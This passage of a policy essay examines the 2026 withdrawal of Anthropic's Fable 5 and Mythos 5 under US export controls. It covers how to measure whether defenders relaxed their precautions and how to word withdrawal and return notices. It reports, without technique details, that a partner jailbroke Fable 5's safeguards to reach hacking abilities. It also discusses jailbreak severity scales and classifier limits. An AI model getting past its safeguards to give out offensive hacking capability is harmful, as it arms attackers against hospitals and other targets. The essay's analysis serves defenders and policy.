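The export controls were lifted only 18 days after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is too short a period for a modest slowdown in fixing flaws to show clearly. For example, teams might normally close flaws at a steady rate that leaves 35 percent open after 28 days. If they worked 10 percent more slowly throughout the withdrawal and then returned to normal, about 37 percent of the flaws listed on the first day would still be open after 28 days, as would about 36 percent of those listed halfway through. By comparison, growth in workload had changed the share still open after 28 days by eight points in a year.

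Researchers would also have few flaws to study. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data include 1,766 entries from CISA's list as of early November 2026. After the first day's batch, CISA has added an average of about 15 every 18 days, so one unusually hard-to-fix flaw could change the result.

Microsoft's own releases would also have disrupted the comparison. Its June update, released three days before the order, fixed a record number of flaws. *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the 14 July update fixed at least 570, almost three times as many. A team that was slow in late June may have been working through the June fixes, and its July figures include the July fixes.

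The surge was also connected to the withdrawn models. Alspach (2026), in *Microsoft's Gigantic AI-Fueled Bug Disclosure Signals New Era For Security*, reports that security providers linked it to models such as Claude Mythos. If such a model were taken offline, researchers might find fewer flaws for a while. Teams would then have less to fix and might look more diligent, even if they had relaxed.

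CISA changed its patching rules at the same time. Its June directive gave agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, but they had until about 7 December to meet its deadlines in every case, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, so there is no single date on which the directive's effect should appear. CISA's acting director also urged private companies to follow the new approach, so they aren't an unaffected comparison group.

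Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that CISA ended its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September. Anyone using the bulletin to measure workload would need another source for the autumn.

A better test would be a ban that lasted several months and started on different dates in different countries, just as American states introduced seat belt laws at different times. But people might hear about a foreign ban and react before their own began.

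### Four reasons why defences might weaken

Weaker defences after a withdrawal don't have to mean that anybody felt safer. Each of the four likely causes should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Where it should appear | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Organisations that heard the news, whether or not they used the model | Managers think an attack is less likely |
| Loss of a defensive tool | Organisations that used the model | The weakness starts at once and mostly ends when the tool returns |
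| Substitution | Organisations that switched to another model | Staff run as many checks as before, but the new model misses more flaws |
| Staff or money moved to compliance | Organisations under new rules | Total security hours stay level, but more of them go on reports and audits |

Suppose the share of organisations that patch on time falls by 9 percentage points among those that used the model and followed the news, by 3 points among those that only followed the news, and by 1 point among those that did neither. The 1-point fall would reflect whatever affected everyone, such as a surge in flaws. News of the ban would account for another 2 points, and losing the tool or switching to a worse one would account for the remaining 6. Records of which AI tools staff used, and what they found, could help to separate the effects of losing the tool and switching. This arithmetic assumes that the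 effects add up, which they may not, because a manager who has lost a scanner may be too worried for news of the ban to be reassuring.

The 2 points could still include compliance work if organisations that follow the news also have more rules to obey. Staff timesheets would help show whether they do. Under CISA's directive, for example, an agency has to look for signs of a break-in when it fixes the most dangerous flaws. This check may delay the next fix, but it is useful security work. Hours spent only on proving to an auditor that the agency made the check are a better sign of displacement.

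Because attackers can switch models too, researchers should measure precautions directly and not infer them from the number of breaches.

### What would count against risk compensation?

The clearest evidence against risk compensation would come from managers who knew about the ban, believed it had made them safer and were free to relax their precautions, but kept them up. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a fall in precautions would matter, then show that the true fall is probably smaller. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will often miss a real one.

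With 1,560 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. If both groups kept a precaution equally often, the experiment would be good evidence against a five-point fall. If the group that read about the ban kept the precaution 2 points less often, the true fall could be as large as 5.5 points, so the experiment couldn't rule out a five-point fall.

For rare events such as breaches, researchers should report the absolute difference as well as the ratio. Dunn and Glidden describe a hypothetical trial in which 8 people catch HIV on one drug and 15 on another, over 5,000 person-years each. The second rate is nearly twice the first, and could plausibly be five times as high. But the difference is only 1.4 infections per 1,000 person-years, and probably no more than 3.3. They suggest judging a new drug by that difference, both on its own and relative to the number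 of infections expected without any drug. A study of a ban could similarly compare the number of extra breaches after the ban with the number it was expected to prevent.

Measuring how safe people feel also keeps researchers from wrongly ruling out risk compensation when precautions don't change. If managers never felt safer, the result would show that this ban didn't reassure them, but not how they would respond to one that did. If precautions fell although managers felt no safer, researchers should check whether the cause was the loss of a tool, a worse replacement or new paperwork.

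## What should be said when a model is withdrawn?

People need to know how much danger is left after a withdrawal and which precautions to keep. Neither the US government nor Anthropic advised defenders on precautions in their main statements about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. There seem to be no published tests of how to word a withdrawal notice, so most advice on writing one has to come from research on medical tests, floods and warning labels.

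### What the public heard in June

The Commerce Department acted by private letter, and Anthropic announced the shutdown. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Reporters soon obtained the letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Freifeld, writing for Reuters, reports that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

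The White House's side came mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. After talking to people inside and outside government, Sacks posted on X that he believed a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or take the model down. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks called the problem serious and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched it. An official who spoke to FOX Business blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China already had access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed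 the jailbreak.

A hospital manager would draw a different conclusion from each of these reasons. If the problem was a jailbreak of Fable 5, the shutdown took a tool from ordinary criminals, who could look for another. If the problem was foreign military intelligence, most hospitals were already unlikely targets. If somebody had already copied Mythos, switching it off would not get the copy back.

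Anthropic said more about the remaining risk, but only to argue against the order. In its 12 June statement, it described the flaws exposed by the jailbreak as minor and previously known, said the same level of capability was "widely available from other models", and called the order a misunderstanding. Readers could take this to mean that other models posed the same danger, and so keep patching. They could also decide that there had never been much danger, which is reassuring in a different way and clearly served Anthropic's interests.

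None of these statements included advice for defenders on what to do. The closest thing to a warning came from Edgard Capdevielle of Nozomi Networks, a company that sells security products. He told SC Media, in *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, that "restricting access to advanced AI does not reduce cyber risk". Government agencies published urgent advice on patching that month, but they didn't connect it to the withdrawal.

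Officials were also unclear about other companies' models. Digital Today, citing The Information, reported that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to them, and a government official attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal to fix its models. Someone who heard this might assume the government had checked the other models and found them safe.

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick about this in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Its twelve questions included whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide. The members wanted answers by 26 June. On that day, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity of the flaw "remains contested". In a 1 July headline,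 Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) still described the controls as ones the department "never explained".

According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department defended the order in July, saying that it was based on the government's own evaluation and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre thought Fable 5's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Without the test results, the public can't tell how both accounts could be true.

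### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no shared standard for judging the jailbreak, which Sacks called serious and Anthropic called narrow. Anthropic made this point on 30 June, writing that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic's proposed scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and includes a measure of how much capability a jailbreak adds. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams already use for software flaws.

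A score would have made the June dispute easier to follow, but it could also falsely reassure people. A jailbreak scores low on added capability if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing. A low score can therefore mean that attackers already have what they need, while the public would probably read it as "not very dangerous". The scale also grades only jailbreaks, so it would not cover stolen access or the diversion to foreign intelligence services that Lutnick gave as the reason for the order. Officials who publish a score should explain in a sentence what it measures.

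### Do warnings about remaining risk work?

Medical researchers have most directly tested how wording affects people's sense of risk. In *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020) asked 1,204 British adults about a test for past COVID-19 infection. Some read about an "immunity" test, passport or certificate, and others read about an "antibody" one. In the first group, 19 percent thought a person with a positive result would have no risk of catching the virus, compared with 10 percent in the second. People who saw no risk were more likely to say they would wash their hands less. By analogy, officials who say they have "eliminated" or "neutralised" a threat may be promising more than they mean to.

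An explicit sentence about the remaining risk can help too. *Women's understanding of a "normal smear test result"* (Marteau, Senior and Sasieni, 2001) found that more women understood that a normal result leaves some risk of cervical cancer when a sentence explained this. In the experiment on messages about immunity after COVID-19, cautious wording seems to have fully prevented the drop in intentions to keep a distance. But these experiments measured what people understood or intended, not whether they took precautions such as paying for a night shift.

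The effect of wording is harder to isolate in real life. Vaccinated people in Britain mostly kept up their precautions while the authorities still expected them to, but everyone heard the same advice at the same time, and much of it was legally binding.

In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people thought flooding more dangerous when they read its probability over 30 years than over one year. Officials could apply this when a model is withdrawn. Suppose a hospital's chance of a serious breach falls from 10 to 8 percent a year. Officials could tell the hospital that its risk has fallen by a fifth, or that it still has about a one-in-three chance of a breach in the next five years, even if the gain lasts. Both statements are correct, but the hospital is less likely to cancel its night security shift after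 hearing the second.

The survey of residents behind the levees in Stockton, California, suggests that saying nothing about flood risk works poorly. American rules for car recalls require the manufacturer's letter to owners to describe the defect, the danger, and any precautions to take until the repair. That is a sensible template for an AI notice, though it comes from a legal requirement and not an experiment. The research on the 2007 toy recalls measured sales, so it doesn't help with wording.

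Telling people how fact-checkers choose which headlines to label did not stop them from trusting the unlabelled ones more. A notice that says "we have not tested other models" might be just as ineffective unless it also says what precautions to take with them. Those precautions should come near the top, in a few words, because people may not read far. At the US health system that tested phishing training, staff often closed the training page immediately. In the other large phishing trial, short warnings on suspicious emails worked nearly as well as detailed ones.

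### A model notice

Just Security's article suggests that the Commerce Department should have published guidance on the threat, how to deal with it, and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. That covers much of what defenders need, but they also need to know how long the benefit of the withdrawal might last, what to do in the meantime, and when they will hear more.

The notice below is for an invented case in which a regulator orders a company, Aldmoor, to switch off its model Tarn 4. The right-hand column covers the same points in wording that would falsely reassure people.

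| Part | Notice | Falsely reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| What the order removes, and from whom | At 6 pm today Aldmoor switched off Tarn 4 for all customers, on our order. Users had found a way to make it write working attack code. | We have taken decisive action to protect the public from a dangerous AI model. |
| What remains available | Other AI models can do much of the same work, and attackers still have any code they made with Tarn 4. | Criminals can no longer use Tarn 4. |
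| How long the gain may last | We expect this to slow some attackers for a few months at most. | The order remains in force until further notice. |
| Which precautions to keep or strengthen | Security teams: keep to your patching schedule, and replace any checks you ran with Tarn 4. Other AI developers: test your models for the same fault this week. Insurers and auditors: keep your security requirements. Everyone else: keep installing updates. | You do not need to do anything. |
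| What would change this advice | We will revise it if attacks increase or we find the same fault elsewhere. Tarn 4 may return once outside testers have checked the repair. Its return will not be a reason to relax. | Tarn 4 will return only when it is safe. |
| Next update | Noon on Thursday, even if we have nothing new. | We will provide updates as appropriate. |

Almost everything in the right-hand column could be true, which is why an official might approve it. The first line praises the regulator without saying who has lost access. Readers need to know this because an order can affect more people than it names. In June, the government barred foreign nationals from using the models, and every customer lost access. Who has lost access also matters abroad. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a British MP, complained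 that British hospitals had been piloting the model.

"Criminals can no longer use Tarn 4" may lead readers to think that criminals can no longer do what Tarn 4 helped them do. The left-hand version corrects this, and real AI evidence supports it, because Anthropic found that every other model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. A regulator would have to run such a comparison for each new case. If the withdrawn model were far ahead of its rivals, a more hopeful sentence would be justified.

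Lutnick's phrase in the June letter, "until further notice", describes how long the order lasts, but defenders care more about how long the benefit lasts, which could be much shorter. Some AI evidence also supports the estimate of a few months, since open-weight models were about six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity in October 2026. Officials should give a range for how long the benefit will last and revise it if a rival model catches up sooner.

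The sentence "You do not need to do anything" probably does the most harm. The writer may have meant that customers have nothing to install, but a busy manager could take it as permission to return to monthly patching. The notice gives each group its own instruction because only some groups can act on any given instruction. The advice to replace lost checks comes from the open letter in June, whose signatories said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Bracy also quotes the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who recommends planning for the sudden loss of an AI model as part of ordinary business continuity. The line for insurers and auditors is based on an analogy with flood insurance, where an official map change can end a requirement even if nobody feels safer.

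Promising that Tarn 4 will return "only when it is safe" leads people to take its return as proof of safety. The notice instead names a test, which would also answer the congressional question about criteria for restoring access. A fixed time for the next update gives journalists and managers less reason to guess. On 12 June, Anthropic similarly promised more details within 24 hours.

Evidence about AI can therefore supply many of the facts in a notice. The expectation that the left-hand version would keep more people careful is based on analogies with medical tests, flood risk and warning labels. A regulator could test it cheaply before the next withdrawal by showing each version to a random half of a group of security managers.

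### Reasons to say less

Naming the models that can do the same work would help some attackers choose a replacement. Anthropic named GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 in June, but security professionals were already discussing both in public, and a skilled attacker would have known about them. The risk is greater when the comparison comes from private tests. In that case, a notice can say that "several widely available models" share the ability without naming them, while the regulator tells the developers of those models privately. Defenders lose little, because they should patch the same way whichever model an attacker picks.

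Secrecy can be justified for the jailbreak until the developer has fixed it, and for intelligence about who has gained access. Commerce normally keeps this kind of letter private, as Just Security explains, although the department had never issued one so broad. The four members of Congress accepted that some answers might need a classified meeting. But advice to keep patching reveals no secrets, and the government could have published it on 12 June without explaining anything else.

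Officials also want credit for acting, and saying how little they have achieved looks like admitting failure. But it may hurt them less than they fear. In the research on carbon taxes and nudges, people who learned how little the nudge would do still liked it, and they no longer turned against the tax. Officials who claim a modest success also look better when the next attack comes. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the AI industry devote heavy resources to restricting access and underfund work to make systems harder to attack. Mentioning the other defences in the notice at least reminds legislators that those defences need funding.

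Warning fatigue is a better reason for restraint. A security team facing the 570 or more fixes in Microsoft's July update has little need for another email telling it to patch. Regulators could put the advice in bulletins that teams already read, and send a separate notice only to teams that must do something new, such as replace a scanner.

The best argument for saying little is that a notice may lead people to overestimate how much a withdrawal has reduced the threat, which is the mistake it is meant to correct. Many people never hear about a withdrawal, and some who do won't think it affects them. The formula for relaxed defences can show when this matters. Suppose a ban removes 5 percent of the threat, and everyone relaxes their defences enough to raise it again by 30 percent of the reduction they believe in. Managers who saw only the headlines think the threat has fallen by 30 percent.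 Those who read the notice think it has fallen by 10 percent, because even a good notice leaves some exaggeration.

| What the manager knows | Believed fall in the threat | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the ban | 0% | −5% |
| Headlines only | 30% | +4% |
| The notice, with or without headlines | 10% | −2% |

The notice reduces harm among managers who had seen the headlines but slightly increases it among those who hadn't heard of the ban. With these numbers, it reduces total harm only if at least about a third of its readers would have heard the news anyway. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of telling people to replace a lost tool. It still suggests, as a rule of thumb, that officials should fully explain a widely reported withdrawal, but that a short message to customers is enough when a developer quietly retires a model few people used.

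Early statements can also be wrong. Two weeks after the June order, outsiders still disagreed about how serious the flaw was, so a confident statement about the remaining risk, published on the first evening, might have needed correcting. Advice about precautions is safer to publish early, because prompt patching is worthwhile under almost any account of what happened.

### When the model comes back

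People may take a model's return as proof that it is safe, and the official wording in June encouraged this. On 26 June, when Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Four days later, Lutnick announced on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded the officials.

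"Approve" is a strong word for a model that officials had treated as a national security risk the week before. There may also have been an earlier approval, which lasted three days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and agreed to it.

Anthropic's announcement was more informative. The company described the new classifier, acknowledged that it would block more harmless requests, and predicted "many minor jailbreaks" and some narrow harmful ones. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) criticizes the company for making only vague statements about the technical changes, which seems harsh given that description. After the model returned, Anthropic also published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Defenders most need to know which harms such classifiers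 are not designed to prevent, because they still have to deal with those themselves.

The most quotable number in the announcement, the new classifier's success rate of more than 99 percent, covers only the technique from Amazon's report, but readers could easily remember it as the share of all attacks stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, and that the classifier does nothing about undiscovered techniques.

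Customers also need to know what could cause the model to be withdrawn again. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria and did not promise customers any notice (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, advises customers to add a notice requirement to their contracts.

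For the invented case, the regulator might write:

> Tarn 4 is available again. Aldmoor now blocks the method that led to our order, and outside testers could not make it work. We expect people to find other methods. We have not certified Tarn 4 as safe. Keep following the precautions in our first notice, and if you relaxed any of them while Tarn 4 was offline, restore them today.

The last sentence is needed because attackers regain access to the model on the same day as everyone else. A hospital that had slowed its patching during the withdrawal would then face the old threat with weaker defences. This advice follows from how a withdrawal works, but nobody has measured whether organisations would act on it.
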